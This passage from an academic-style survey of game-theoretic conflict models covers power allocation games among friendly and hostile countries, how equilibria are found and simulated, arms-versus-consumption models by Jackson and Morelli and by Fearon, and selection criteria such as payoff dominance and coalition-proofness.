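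Zhang and colleagues' construction finds none of the three. If it starts by rearranging country 1's attacks, country 1 uses 4 units against country 3 and its other 4 against country 2, which is left with a reserve of 2. No further step applies, so country 2 ends up safe and the others precarious. If it starts with country 2 or country 3, country 1 ends up safe with a reserve of 6. The construction therefore reaches only two of the 15 classes, which is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists but a poor basis for prediction.

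### When all countries are enemies

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about how many countries can be safe when three or more countries with positive power are all hostile to one another.

The countries can never all be safe in an equilibrium. If they were, the strongest country would gain a point by overpowering the weakest, which it can always do by itself.

What else can happen depends on whether one country is stronger than all the others combined. If so, it is the only safe country in every equilibrium, because the others cannot threaten it enough and it can afford to hold down all of them. If not, there is always an equilibrium in which no country is safe. For three countries with an even total, two enemies $i$ and $j$ send each other

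$$\frac{p_i+p_j-p_k}{2}$$

where $p_k$ is the power of the third country. Powers of 8, 6 and 4 give the mutual attacks of 5, 3 and 1 above.

An odd total needs an extra step, because matched attacks always use an even number of units. Zhang and colleagues set aside one unit from each of the three strongest countries, match the rest, and then add the three units back in a ring, so that each country sends one more unit and receives one more. Suppose the powers are 8, 6 and 5. Country 1 sends 5 units to country 2 and 3 to country 3, country 2 sends 4 to country 1 and 2 to country 3, and country 3 sends 4 to country 1 and 1 to country 2. The threats they face are then 8, 6 and 5, equal to their powers.

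In *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments*, Li and colleagues proved that if power is divisible and each country is weaker than all the others combined, then each country is the sole survivor in some equilibrium. The same game can therefore have an equilibrium in which every country survives and, for each country, another in which only that country survives. The result can fail when power comes in whole units. If three countries have one unit each, the two losers would each have to face a threat of 2, which takes four units, but the countries have only three.

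If hostility runs only between two camps, the conditions are stricter for an equilibrium in which all countries are precarious and enemies match each other's attacks. Li and colleagues showed that every group within a camp must then face enemies with at least as much combined power as its own. Since this applies to each whole camp, the two camps must have equal total power. In the two-neighbour example the totals are 9 and 10, so there is no such equilibrium.

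### Why exact search becomes hard

The number of outcome classes triples with each additional country and reaches about 3.5 billion for 20 countries. Li and colleagues found it difficult to write out the conditions even for their three-country example. They describe the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet many conditions at once. Such problems can be very hard to solve.

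Checking whether a single allocation is an equilibrium is much easier under the 2025 rule. An analyst works out how many resources each country would need to hold down each enemy, then counts how many enemies it could hold down with the resources it has, starting with the one that requires the fewest. A country with friends also has to choose how many to rescue, but for any given number it again starts with those that require the fewest resources. With the weights of the 2018 version, the country has to find the most valuable set of targets that its resources can cover. This is the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient method in general.

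Another exact search is possible when power comes in whole numbers. *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm* (Dragotto and Scatamacchia, 2021) covers games in which each player's choices are whole numbers within limits. The analyst picks a measure of welfare, such as the sum of all payoffs, and a solver finds the combination of choices that maximises it. The program then checks whether any player would gain by deviating. If so, it adds a condition that this player must get at least as much as the deviation would give it. This condition excludes the rejected combination but no equilibrium. The solver then searches again, and the first combination from which no player would gain by deviating is the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The method can also list all the pure equilibria.

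The 2025 power allocation game fits this format, since extra yes-or-no variables can represent its payoff thresholds. The survey *Integer Programming Games* (2023) also describes a branching method for whole-number games, but it would not work here because it requires smooth payoffs and this game's payoffs jump.

Exact search still takes a lot of computation. *Locally Optimal Solutions for Integer Programming Games* (2025) points out that even checking one candidate generally means solving a separate optimisation problem for every player. Dragotto and Scatamacchia add that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is harder still in the worst case. The power allocation game always has a pure equilibrium, so it doesn't require that step.

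### Simulation, and what it can miss

For real countries, researchers have used simulation instead. Zhang and colleagues start each run with a random allocation, then repeatedly pick a country at random and change its allocation to a best response to the others. When no country has been able to gain during 10,000 consecutive updates, they record the result as an equilibrium. They do 10,000 runs and take a country's survival likelihood to be the share of equilibria in which it is not in danger.

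In a game without friends, countries must eventually run out of moves that improve their payoffs, because the game has a potential function. But which equilibria the procedure finds depends on what a country does when several allocations are equally good for it. Zhang and colleagues don't specify this in their description of the procedure.

If a country moves only when it can gain, the simulation will rarely find the all-precarious class in the three-enemies example. Only 258 of the 18,900 possible starting allocations (1.4%) are in that class or one country's move away from it, so most runs are likely to stop somewhere else first.

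Now suppose that a country picks at random among its best responses, even when switching gains it nothing. In the equilibrium where only country 1 is out of danger, country 1 can switch to sending 5 and 3, and country 2 to sending 5 and 1, without either losing anything. Country 3 then gains by sending 3 and 1, which leaves every country precarious. A few similar moves lead from each of the table's other examples to the all-precarious class. No moves lead out of that class, because each country there has only one best response. If the runs are long enough, the all-precarious class becomes the usual result, although it was rare under the other rule.

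In the two-neighbour example, countries that choose randomly among tied best responses eventually stop holding back. If country 3 sends 3 units or fewer, country 1 is indifferent among all its allocations and will sooner or later send 4 or 5. Country 3 can then gain by joining in. Once both apply pressure, neither has a best response that ends it. A simulation of this kind would therefore omit the holding-back equilibria, which are also missing from the published list.

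Friends create a different risk, because best responses may then cycle. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives an example of a game with a pure equilibrium that play never reaches from certain starting points. Such games seem to be rare when there are many players. In *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024) proved that when many players have two actions each and random payoffs, best responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability before they get stuck in a set of outcomes that contains none.

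Whether players reach an equilibrium can also depend on the order in which they move and on whether they accept any improvement or only the best one. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) cites work by Heinrich and colleagues in which players who moved in random order reached an equilibrium, while those who took turns in a fixed order generally did not. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a proof that players who accept any improvement usually reach a pure equilibrium if there is one, while those who insist on the best response usually fail. All these results are about games whose payoffs are drawn independently at random. Payoffs in the power allocation game are closely linked, so the results don't guarantee that a simulation will settle on an equilibrium, but they are a reason to vary the updating rule and compare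 the answers.

If a run has not settled after a fixed number of rounds, Li and colleagues keep the last allocation because they consider it informative, even though it may not be an equilibrium. Under the 2025 rule, an analyst can quickly check each stored allocation by working out what every country's resources would allow, and should discard those that fail before sorting the rest into outcome classes.

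## What each equilibrium does to each country over time

Two equilibria can give every country the same payoff and still lead to very different futures, because a country that is safe now may be stronger later. Zhang and colleagues therefore extend the power allocation game so that a country's power responds to its safety status, while its friends and enemies stay the same. (In the staged version of Li and Morse, power is fixed and relations come and go.)

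### How power and allocations change

At each step, a country picked at random takes a turn. It first adjusts its power. A safe country gains one unit, up to a ceiling $K$ that is the same for all countries. A precarious country keeps the same power, and a country in danger loses one unit unless it has none left. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with postwar GDP data.

The country then revises its allocation while all the others keep theirs. Four rules govern the revision:

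1. It sends no more than before to an enemy that is already not safe or to a friend that is already not in danger. It can send more to other friends and enemies, but only up to the amount that would make them precarious.
2. If any allocation that rule 1 permits would raise its payoff, it picks one of those at random.
3. If none would, it looks for allocations that keep its payoff the same without increasing any attack or changing its support for friends, and picks one of those at random. If there are none, it picks any permitted allocation that keeps its payoff the same.
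4. If it cannot avoid a lower payoff, it picks at random from everything that rule 1 permits.

A country that is not in danger never needs rule 4, because it can leave its attacks and support unchanged and put any new unit in reserve. Rule 3 matters most for equilibrium selection because many allocations in this game tie, and rule 3 breaks the ties in favour of less fighting.

### Two futures for the two-neighbour example

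Let $K$ be at least 10, and suppose countries 1 and 3 send 4 and 5 units against country 2, for a joint pressure of 9. Country 2 sends 5 units against country 1 and its other 4 against country 3. Countries 1 and 2 are precarious, country 3 is safe, and the payoffs are (4, 4, 4).

- When country 1 takes a turn, its power stays at 5. Rule 1 stops it from sending more, because country 2 is already not safe. If it sent less, country 2 would become safe and country 1 would lose a point, so it repeats its allocation.
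- When country 2 takes a turn, its power stays at 9. It would need at least 10 units to hold down both neighbours, so it can't improve its payoff. It has to keep 5 units on country 1, but the 4 units it sends against country 3 achieve nothing. Under rule 3 it withdraws them into its reserve, perhaps over several turns.
- When country 3 takes a turn, its power rises from 5 to 6. It also has to keep its attack as it is, so the new unit goes into its reserve. On its next turn its power rises to 7, and so on.

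None of these moves changes any country's safety status, so the same thing happens on every later turn until country 3 reaches the ceiling. The powers end at $(5, 9, K)$. With $K = 12$, country 3 needs seven turns to get there.

If country 2 holds down country 3 instead, the outcomes for countries 1 and 3 swap and the powers end at $(K, 9, 5)$. The one-shot payoffs are (4, 4, 4) in both cases, but country 2's choice of target determines which neighbour grows to the ceiling $K$ and which stays at 5 permanently.

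Country 2 also ends up in a weaker position than its payoff suggests. Once country 3 has 10 units, it could endanger country 2 without help, but it never does because rule 1 forbids attacks that bring no gain.

### Where the other equilibria lead

The example's other equilibria are less stable. If the neighbours send nothing and country 2 sends 5 units against country 1, countries 2 and 3 are both safe, so both grow. Country 2 can hold down both neighbours as soon as it is 5 units ahead of country 3, and country 3 can hold down country 2 as soon as it catches up. Whichever country does this first grows to the ceiling, and the other stops growing.

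Country 2 starts 4 units ahead. Its lead rises by one on each of its own turns and falls by one on each of country 3's. If each country is equally likely to take the next turn and the ceiling is too high to matter, the lead reaches 5 before it reaches 0 with probability 4/5. If the neighbours fail to coordinate, each neighbour loses a single point in the one-shot game, but over time the failure will probably leave them facing an enemy with power $K$.

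Under joint pressure of 10, country 2 is in danger and loses a unit on each turn it takes. Either neighbour can withdraw one unit without making country 2 safe, and under rule 3 each does so with probability 1/2 on its turn. Country 2 therefore has an even chance of becoming precarious before it loses anything. As long as neither neighbour withdraws, it keeps shrinking, and below 5 units it can no longer hold down either of them.

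| Starting equilibrium, with country 2 sending 5 units against country 1 | One-shot payoffs | Final powers |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours send nothing | (3, 4, 3) | country 2 reaches $K$ with probability 4/5, country 3 with probability 1/5 |
| Joint pressure of exactly 9 | (4, 4, 4) | $(5, 9, K)$ |
| Joint pressure of 10 | (4, 1, 4) | $(5, 9, K)$ with probability 1/2; otherwise country 2 ends below 9 |

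In the three-enemies example, the equilibria in which all countries are precarious never change. The countries' powers stay at 8, 6 and 4, and no country can withdraw a unit without freeing an enemy.

In the equilibrium where country 1 sends 4 units against country 3 and no other country attacks, countries 1 and 2 are safe and both grow. Country 1 can hold down both enemies once it leads country 2 by 4, and country 2 can hold down country 1 once it catches up. Country 1's lead starts at 2, halfway between these two thresholds, so with a high ceiling the two countries are equally likely to become dominant. Which one does depends on who happens to take more turns early on, not on the starting equilibrium.

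### Where the process comes to rest

The process is at rest when no country would change its power or its allocation if it took a turn. Every safe country must then have power $K$, since otherwise it would still be growing. No country can be attacking a safe enemy, because under rule 3 it would withdraw an attack that achieves nothing.

No country can be in danger when the game is at rest either. A country in danger that has any power left would lose a unit on its next turn, so any country in danger must have no power. But attacks among countries in danger cancel out when their support and threat are added together, so at least one of them must face an attack from a country that is not in danger. That attacker could withdraw a unit without making its victim safe, and under rule 3 it eventually would.

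At rest, every country is either safe (at the ceiling and free from attack) or precarious. Precarious countries count as surviving, so even a country with no power can count as surviving. If nobody attacks it, its support and threat are both 0, which makes it precarious.

Zhang and colleagues show that every resting point is also an equilibrium of the one-shot game played with the final powers. Rule 1 limits what a country can send only by ruling out sending more than is needed. A country could trim any profitable change to fit rule 1 and still keep the gain, so if applying rule 2 reveals no improvement, there is none.

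An equilibrium of the one-shot game may not last. Joint pressure of 10 is an equilibrium, but it cannot last because it leaves country 2 in danger with power left to lose. Joint pressure of exactly 9 isn't a resting point at the original powers either, because country 3 is still growing. But the safety statuses it produces do last, so it is a better guide to the long run.

### Why the process always settles

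Zhang and colleagues prove that the process reaches a resting point after a finite number of turns with probability 1, whatever the starting powers and allocations.

Power comes in whole units and cannot exceed $K$, so there are only finitely many possible situations. It is therefore enough to show that from each of them, some sequence of turns and random choices leads to a resting point. The process keeps getting new chances to follow such a sequence, and with probability 1 it eventually does. When at least one country is precarious, a suitable sequence has four phases:

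1. Only countries that are not in danger take turns. Their moves never reduce the number of precarious countries, because rule 1 ensures that a country whose status they turn to their advantage becomes exactly precarious. This phase continues until the number can rise no further.
2. Only precarious countries take turns. If one of them raises its payoff at this point, it must become safe itself, since otherwise the number of precarious countries would rise. It can become safe only by cutting its support for friends. The total support between friends is finite, so these moves run out.
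3. Precarious countries withdraw their attacks on enemies that are not precarious, one unit at a time.
4. Safe countries grow to the ceiling and then withdraw their attacks on enemies that are not precarious.

After the fourth phase, no country is still in danger, because any such country would have no attacker outside danger, which is impossible. The proof also shows that no country can gain by changing its allocation. If one could, some move during the process would have raised the number of precarious countries, contradicting the first phase. A separate argument shows that if no country is precarious at the start, the process can reach either a situation with a precarious country or a resting point where every country is safe.

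The theorem does not establish how long this takes or which resting point the process reaches. The four phases are one possible path, chosen because it is easy to analyse, and a typical run may look nothing like it.

### How far this selects an equilibrium

Under the process, a country in danger keeps losing power until its enemies ease off or it has none left. An equilibrium in which a country is in danger is therefore temporary, and an analyst has a reason to set it aside. In the three-enemies example, this would remove the equilibria in which only one country survives.

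It is a weak criterion in other respects. In the two-neighbour example it cannot choose between $(5, 9, K)$ and $(K, 9, 5)$, because both are resting points and the process keeps whichever target country 2 had at the start. From other starting points it gives each resting point a probability that depends on the order in which countries move and on the tie-breaking rules.

The process also answers a slightly different question from the analyst's. The analyst began with powers of 5, 9 and 5, but the resting point $(5, 9, K)$ is an equilibrium among countries with powers of 5, 9 and $K$. The process predicts where a rivalry will end up, which may be of little help in predicting what the countries will do in the next crisis.

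Finally, the countries in this model do not look ahead. Country 2 cares only about the current safety statuses, so it does not try to stop a neighbour from growing to the ceiling. A government that expected its enemy to grow would probably treat that growth as a harm, and the ties that rule 3 breaks at random might then disappear.

### Average power and inequality in larger networks

Zhang and colleagues also used the process to study how the pattern of friendship and hostility affects countries' long-run power. They generated random networks of 100 countries, gave the countries random starting powers and ran each simulation until it settled. They recorded the average power and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all countries are equally powerful. Every safe country ends at the ceiling, so average power depends heavily on how many countries end up safe.

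Average power fell and inequality rose when more pairs of countries had a relationship of any kind, and also when more of those relationships were hostile.

The researchers then held the numbers of friendly and hostile relationships fixed and varied only who was friends with whom. A network is structurally balanced if its countries form two camps, with only friendship inside each camp and only hostility between them. Frustration measures how far a network is from this pattern. It is very hard to compute exactly for 100 countries, so they approximated it.

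The clearest result came from networks in which 8% of pairs had a relationship and 8% of those relationships were hostile. Among these networks, the more balanced ones had higher average power and less inequality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for a given amount of conflict, a more balanced world is more prosperous and more equal.

To test this, they changed three assumptions at once. Power became divisible, changes in power became random but tended to be larger the further a country's support exceeded its threat, and countries chose best responses instead of following the four rules. All the simulations still settled, and most of the patterns held.

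The exception was networks in which 8% of pairs had a relationship and 92% of those relationships were hostile. In the original model, less balanced networks of this kind were slightly more equal (a correlation of −0.142 between frustration and inequality, p = 0.047). In the alternative model, they were slightly less equal (0.130, p = 0.072). Both correlations are weak, so it is safest to conclude that balance has no reliable effect on inequality when almost all relationships are hostile. The general conclusion is therefore best supported for sparse, mostly friendly networks.

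### When arms come at the expense of consumption

In the model above, a safe country grows stronger without giving anything up, but real governments build arms with resources that their citizens could have consumed. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this trade-off for two countries that also decide whether to fight.

In each period, both countries have resources $X$. They simultaneously choose how much to spend on arms and consume the rest. They then see each other's arms, and either can start a war. More arms give a better chance of winning. War costs each side $c$ and ends the game. The winner takes a share of the loser's future resources, and the loser keeps a share or nothing. If neither attacks, both start again in the next period with no arms. Jackson and Morelli look for equilibria in which countries respond only to current arms levels,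 not to past behaviour.

In one of their examples, a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of total arms. The winner takes half of the loser's resources, and the loser keeps nothing. If $X = 100$ and consumption in the next period is worth half as much as consumption now, the equilibrium depends on the cost of war.

| Cost of war to each country | Arms | Consumption | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
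| 50 or more | none | 100 in every period | none |
| between 12.5 and 50 | vary at random | varies | between 0 and 1 in each period |
| less than 12.5 | 37.5 each | 62.5 at first, then 150 for the winner and 0 for the loser | certain |

Consuming 100 in every period is worth $100 + 50 + 25 + \dots = 200$. A country that secretly prepared a tiny army against an unarmed rival would certainly win. It would consume almost 100 now and 150 in every later period, which is worth $250 - c$. Unarmed peace is therefore an equilibrium only if $c$ is at least 50.

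At the other extreme, if both countries expect war, each does best by arming with 37.5. Fighting at even odds is worth $137.5 - c$, while staying at peace with those arms forever is worth 125. If $c$ is below 12.5, the countries fight to avoid paying for arms in the future, although both would be much better off if neither had armed. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a similar feedback loop, in which arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable and so makes attacking more tempting.

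Peace between armed countries is possible only in special cases, such as when $c$ is exactly 12.5 in this example. If the countries strictly preferred war, they would fight, and if they strictly preferred peace, either could save money by cutting its arms slightly without provoking an attack.

The same game can also have both unarmed peace and certain war as equilibria. Suppose consumption in the next period is worth 70% as much as consumption now, and war costs 130. Unarmed peace is worth about 333 to each country, and attacking an unarmed rival is worth at most 320, so peace is an equilibrium. But if each country expects the other to arm and attack, each chooses an arms level of 87.5. War is then worth 57.5 to each country, and continued peace at those arms levels is worth about 42, so they fight. Jackson and Morelli attribute the certain-war equilibria to a coordination problem, in which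 each country arms heavily because it expects the other to.

### Doves, hawks and deterrents

At intermediate costs of war, the countries have to randomise. If both were certain to arm heavily, each would want to save money by arming less, since neither would want to fight an equal. If both were certain to arm lightly, each would want to arm more and attack.

Jackson and Morelli show that, when the countries are alike and behave alike, this kind of equilibrium always includes three types of arms level. Countries with a "dove" level are sometimes attacked but never attack. Countries with a "hawk" level sometimes attack but are never attacked. A "deterrent" level isn't worth its cost against less-armed rivals, but it discourages attacks from hawks. Without deterrents the equilibrium would not hold, because if being a hawk were worthwhile against doves, it would be even more worthwhile against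 other hawks, and no country would want to be a dove.

A small example shows how often war would happen. As before, $X = 100$ and the next period counts half as much as the current one. War costs 30, and each country can spend 0, 5 or 10 on arms. A country that spends 10 always beats one that spends 0, and a country one spending level higher than its rival wins 70% of the time. In equilibrium, each country chooses 0 with probability 20%, 5 with probability 76% and 10 with probability 4%. War breaks out only when one country spends 10 and the other spends 0, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.20 \times 0.04 = 1.6\%$ in each period. Peace could last for decades, but war comes eventually. Each country's expected payoff is 190, the same as it would get from spending 5 on arms forever in peace.

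Jackson and Morelli suggest that the probabilities could describe a world of many countries, each with a fixed policy, that do not know in advance whom they will face. Under this interpretation, no country has to choose its policy at random.

If hawks become more likely to beat doves, war becomes less common, because more countries choose the deterrent level. If the two sides can sometimes sign a binding settlement, in which the dove pays the hawk not to attack, more countries become hawks. In the example, if a settlement is possible half the time, the share of hawks rises from 4% to 6.7%, and hawks meet doves in 2.7% of periods instead of 1.6%. The risk of war falls only slightly, to 1.3%, and the expected payoff is still 190.

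Jackson and Morelli found that disputes per country and differences in army size both grew between 1816 and 2000, while wars per country declined, as one would expect if settlements had become easier. But they acknowledge that negotiated settlements became less common over this period, which counts against that explanation.

In their model, arms last only one period, which fits soldiers' wages better than tanks or missiles. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, lets arms accumulate. In his simplest version, countries can add one unit per period, and an attacker wins if it has at least $m$ times as many arms as its rival. Two identical countries can then build up until one extra unit would not be enough to win, and stop there, at the smallest whole number of units greater than $1/(m-1)$. Each country builds one unit if $m = 3$ and three units if $m = 1.5$.

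After that, both countries consume all their resources in every period and neither attacks. They devote resources to deterrence only temporarily, whereas countries in Jackson and Morelli's model have to do so every period. But in a version where more arms only improve the chance of winning, Fearon finds that identical countries may also fight at the outset if building up to a stable level would take too many resources.

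## Choosing the equilibrium the countries would agree on

Suppose the countries could talk before allocating their power, but nobody could enforce what they agreed. They could only usefully agree on an equilibrium, because under any other agreement at least one country would gain by breaking it. Several selection criteria are based on which equilibrium they would agree on.

### Payoff dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if no player would do better in any other equilibrium. If all the players like one equilibrium best, they have no obvious reason to settle for another. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made payoff dominance one of their main criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

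In the two-neighbour example, no country can get more than 4 points, and all three get 4 if the neighbours apply joint pressure of exactly 9 and country 2 sends exactly 5 units against its target. Every other equilibrium is worse for at least one country, so payoff dominance leaves 20 of the 570 equilibria.

In half of these equilibria country 2 holds down country 1, and in the other half it holds down country 3. The payoffs are (4, 4, 4) either way, so payoff dominance doesn't determine which neighbour is the target. If the neighbours cared about their long-run power, each would want the other to be the target, and no equilibrium would be payoff dominant.

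Payoff dominance gives every country a veto, so even a country with no power can affect which equilibrium is selected. If we add a country 4 with power 0, whose only enemy is country 3, it gets a point when country 3 is not safe. The original three countries don't mind which neighbour country 2 holds down, so payoff dominance now selects country 3 as the target. If country 1 also has a powerless enemy, the two powerless countries want different targets and no equilibrium is payoff dominant.

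In the three-enemies example, payoff dominance selects the class in which all countries are precarious, because that is every country's best possible outcome. In each of the other 14 outcome classes, at least one country is safe, which lowers each of its enemies' payoffs by one point. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the same holds whenever all countries are enemies and none is stronger than the others combined.

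### Would enemies be content with a stand-off?

This result depends on the rule that a precarious country has survived and its enemies have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues say every country most prefers the outcome in which all countries are precarious, but they also describe that outcome as "widespread vulnerability".

Li and colleagues assume that a country wants its enemies not to survive. Taken literally, this means a country should get a point for an enemy only if that enemy is in danger, so counting a precarious enemy as a success fits poorly with the assumption.

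With that change, the all-precarious outcome in the three-enemies example is no longer an equilibrium. Country 1, for example, could put country 2 in danger by moving one unit from its attack on country 3 to its attack on country 2. Each country is still the sole survivor in some equilibrium and likes that result best, so no equilibrium is payoff dominant.

The two-neighbour example changes in the same way. Country 2 now needs 6 units to defeat a neighbour, and the neighbours need all 10 of theirs to defeat country 2. If country 2 targets country 1, the payoffs are (0, 4, 3) when the neighbours hold back and (1, 1, 4) when they apply joint pressure. Country 2 prefers the first result and its neighbours prefer the second.

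A smaller change, giving each country a small bonus for being safe instead of precarious, is enough to cause disagreement. No countries are friends in either example, so no country can affect its own safety and the equilibria stay the same. But country 2 now likes it best when its neighbours hold back, and each of the three mutual enemies likes it best when it alone is safe.

The original payoffs seem reasonable for governments that mainly want to tie down a rival's forces, as in a policy of containment. They poorly describe a government that wants to destroy its rival or wants a margin of safety. Payoff dominance gives no prediction for such governments in either example.

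### Arms or civilian goods

A country gives up nothing by preparing to fight in the power allocation game, but in the arms-choice matrix, a simpler game, it gives up civilian goods. Two countries each have a budget of 4. Each spends either 2 on arms and 2 on civilian goods, or all 4 on civilian goods. If only one country arms, it attacks, seizes 1 unit of its rival's goods and destroys the remaining 3. The payoffs are the civilian goods each country ends up with, with country A's listed first.

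| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for neither country to arm, because a country that armed alone would get 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to arm, because a country that disarmed alone would get 0 instead of 2. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium in which neither arms.

Relying on the other side is dangerous here, because a country that disarms while its rival arms loses everything. In the two-neighbour example, if country 1 joins the pressure on country 2 and country 3 does not, country 1 does no worse than if it had held back.

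### Aumann's objection

The two countries may not be able to solve this problem by promising not to arm. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise is worthless in games like this one.

If country A intends to keep its promise, it wants B not to arm, because A then gets 4 instead of 0. If A secretly intends to arm, it still wants B not to arm, because A then gets 3 instead of 2. Country A would therefore make the promise whatever it intended to do, so B learns nothing from hearing it and has as much reason to be afraid as it had before the meeting. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's statement that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

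The objection depends on the payoff to a country that arms alone. If attacking an unarmed rival gave a payoff of 1 instead of 3, perhaps because occupation was expensive, a country that meant to arm would prefer an armed rival and have no reason to promise peace. A promise of peace would then be informative, though the game would still have the same two pure equilibria.

The objection also doesn't apply to countries 1 and 3 in the two-neighbour example. If country 1 plans to send 3 units or fewer, country 2 will be safe whatever country 3 does. Country 1 therefore benefits from country 3's attack only if it means to attack too, so country 3 has some reason to believe country 1 when it says it will attack.

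One reply to Aumann is that a promise not to arm is at least self-committing, meaning that if B believes it and doesn't arm, A does best by keeping it. So a country that expects to be believed has no reason to lie. But the reply assumes that B will believe the promise, which is what Aumann disputes. Charness writes that Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would lead to the better equilibrium anyway. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), they reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient results and the view that it is never credible.

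Experiments give each side some support. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) had people play simple two-player coordination games. Without communication, play converged to an equilibrium that was worse for both players. Communication moved play towards the better one, but its effectiveness depended on the payoffs. Clark and colleagues concluded, as Aumann had argued, that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers a particular choice by the other.

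People don't always choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even when it is also risk dominant (roughly, the better bet for players who doubt each other). *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a two-by-two game with such an equilibrium, in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to it.

### Agreements that no group would break

Payoff dominance compares equilibria for all the countries at once, but a smaller group might also reach its own agreement. Coalition-proofness, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, accounts for this. An equilibrium fails the test if the members of some group could all gain by changing their strategies together while the other countries keep theirs fixed. The group's new plan counts only if it is stable, meaning that no smaller group of its members would want to break it.

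This last condition matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because neither player would keep an agreement to cooperate. It is not a strong equilibrium, a stricter standard that rules out any outcome a group could jointly change to benefit all its members. Li and Morse describe coalition-proofness in terms closer to strong equilibrium, but the two standards agree on the cases from the power allocation game discussed here.

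In the two-neighbour example, coalition-proofness eliminates every equilibrium in which the neighbours hold back. If countries 1 and 3 switch to joint pressure, each gains a point and neither then wants to withdraw.

Joint pressure of 10 passes the coalition-proofness test if country 2 sends exactly 5 units against its target. Country 2 is in danger and would like a neighbour to withdraw a unit, but the neighbours already have 4 points each and cannot gain from any deal. Coalition-proofness therefore allows this outcome, whereas payoff dominance excludes it. The two criteria would give the same result here if countries would join a deal that helped others and did not lower their own payoffs.

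### War or armed peace

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), in *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace*, used coalition-proofness to choose between the war and peace equilibria. In their model, two countries dispute a resource over two periods. The countries first decide how much of it to turn into arms, and then either fight over the rest or divide it.

If the countries fight, each country's chance of winning is its share of total arms. War ends trade and may destroy part of the resource, but the winner controls everything that is left and doesn't have to arm in the second period. If they settle, they trade and divide the resource in proportion to their arms, but they have to arm and negotiate again in the second period.

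A country cannot keep the peace alone, so war is an equilibrium if each country expects the other to attack, but peace may be an equilibrium too. Garfinkel and Syropoulos consider coalition-proofness suitable for choosing between them because the countries presumably talk while negotiating. In the 2025 version, *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, they call peace stable if both countries prefer it to war and neither can gain by arming for a surprise attack.

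Their formulas show why both conditions are necessary. Suppose the resource yields 100 per period and each country starts with half. Suppose also that war destroys nothing, both periods matter equally, and trade raises consumption by 19% when the countries' shares are equal.

| What happens | Arms in the first period | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect peace | 22.2 each | 33.0 each |
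| Both expect war | 50 each | 25 each |
| One prepares for war while the other expects peace | 44.4 against 22.2 | 44.4 for the attacker, 22.2 for its victim |

Both countries prefer peace to a war that both expect, but peace is not an equilibrium. A country that secretly doubles its arms wins with probability 2/3 and can expect 44.4 per period, more than it gets from peace. The countries therefore end up at war.

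Three changes could make peace stable in this example:

- **More trade.** The gain from trade would have to be about 54% instead of 19%.
- **More destruction.** War would have to destroy more than about 26% of the resource. Above 40%, peace would be stable even without any trade.
- **Less patience.** The second period would have to matter less than 23% as much as the first.

Patience makes war more attractive here, because victory removes the rival and the need to arm against it. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite experiments by McBride and Skaperdas to support this prediction. In repeated games, patience usually helps cooperation instead, because players who care about the future have more to lose from retaliation.

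When trade and destruction are too small to guarantee peace, peace can still be stable if one country is much larger than the other. The small country has few resources to arm with, so it has little chance of winning a war. The large country needs few arms to face such a weak rival, so it would save little by eliminating it. Countries of equal size arm most heavily under a settlement, so they have the most to gain from a final victory.

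If trade at least doubles what equal countries can consume, they can also live in peace without arms. When trade exactly doubles consumption, each country gets 100 per period in unarmed peace. Armed peace is also an equilibrium, but each country puts 16.7 into arms and gets only 66.7. Both countries prefer the unarmed equilibrium, as in the arms-choice matrix, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos select it. If the countries are unequal and trade is very valuable, the smaller one may prefer armed peace because arms bring it a larger share. In that case, neither kind of peace is better for both countries, but Garfinkel and Syropoulos still treat armed peace as the stable one.

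Aumann's objection is a problem for the appeal to negotiations. Whether a country plans to settle or to launch a surprise attack, it wants its rival to have few arms, so it would promise peace either way. Both sides may therefore learn from the talks that they would be better off at peace, but gain no reason to trust each other.

### Can enemies agree?

Li and Morse reject both kinds of test for the power allocation game. They argue that Pareto optimality, which requires that nobody can gain without someone else losing, is poorly suited to conflicts in which the players follow a "winner-takes-all" logic. They also think it may be far-fetched to imagine a country joining a coalition with its enemies.

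The first objection is about the payoffs rather than the criterion. If countries want to win everything, their payoffs should reflect that, for example by giving points only for enemies in danger. Neither example then has a payoff-dominant equilibrium, so the criterion makes no prediction rather than a wrong one. The 2025 payoffs already include hostility, and the countries' goals happen to be compatible.

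The objection to coalitions doesn't apply to a deal between countries 1 and 3 in the two-neighbour example, since they aren't enemies. It does matter when the neighbours send 10 units and country 2 sends 6 or more against country 1. Countries 1 and 2 are then both in danger, and the payoffs are (1, 1, 4). If country 1 withdrew one unit and country 2 reduced its attack to 5, both would become precarious and get 4. This would be a limited truce between two countries at war, which is plausible.

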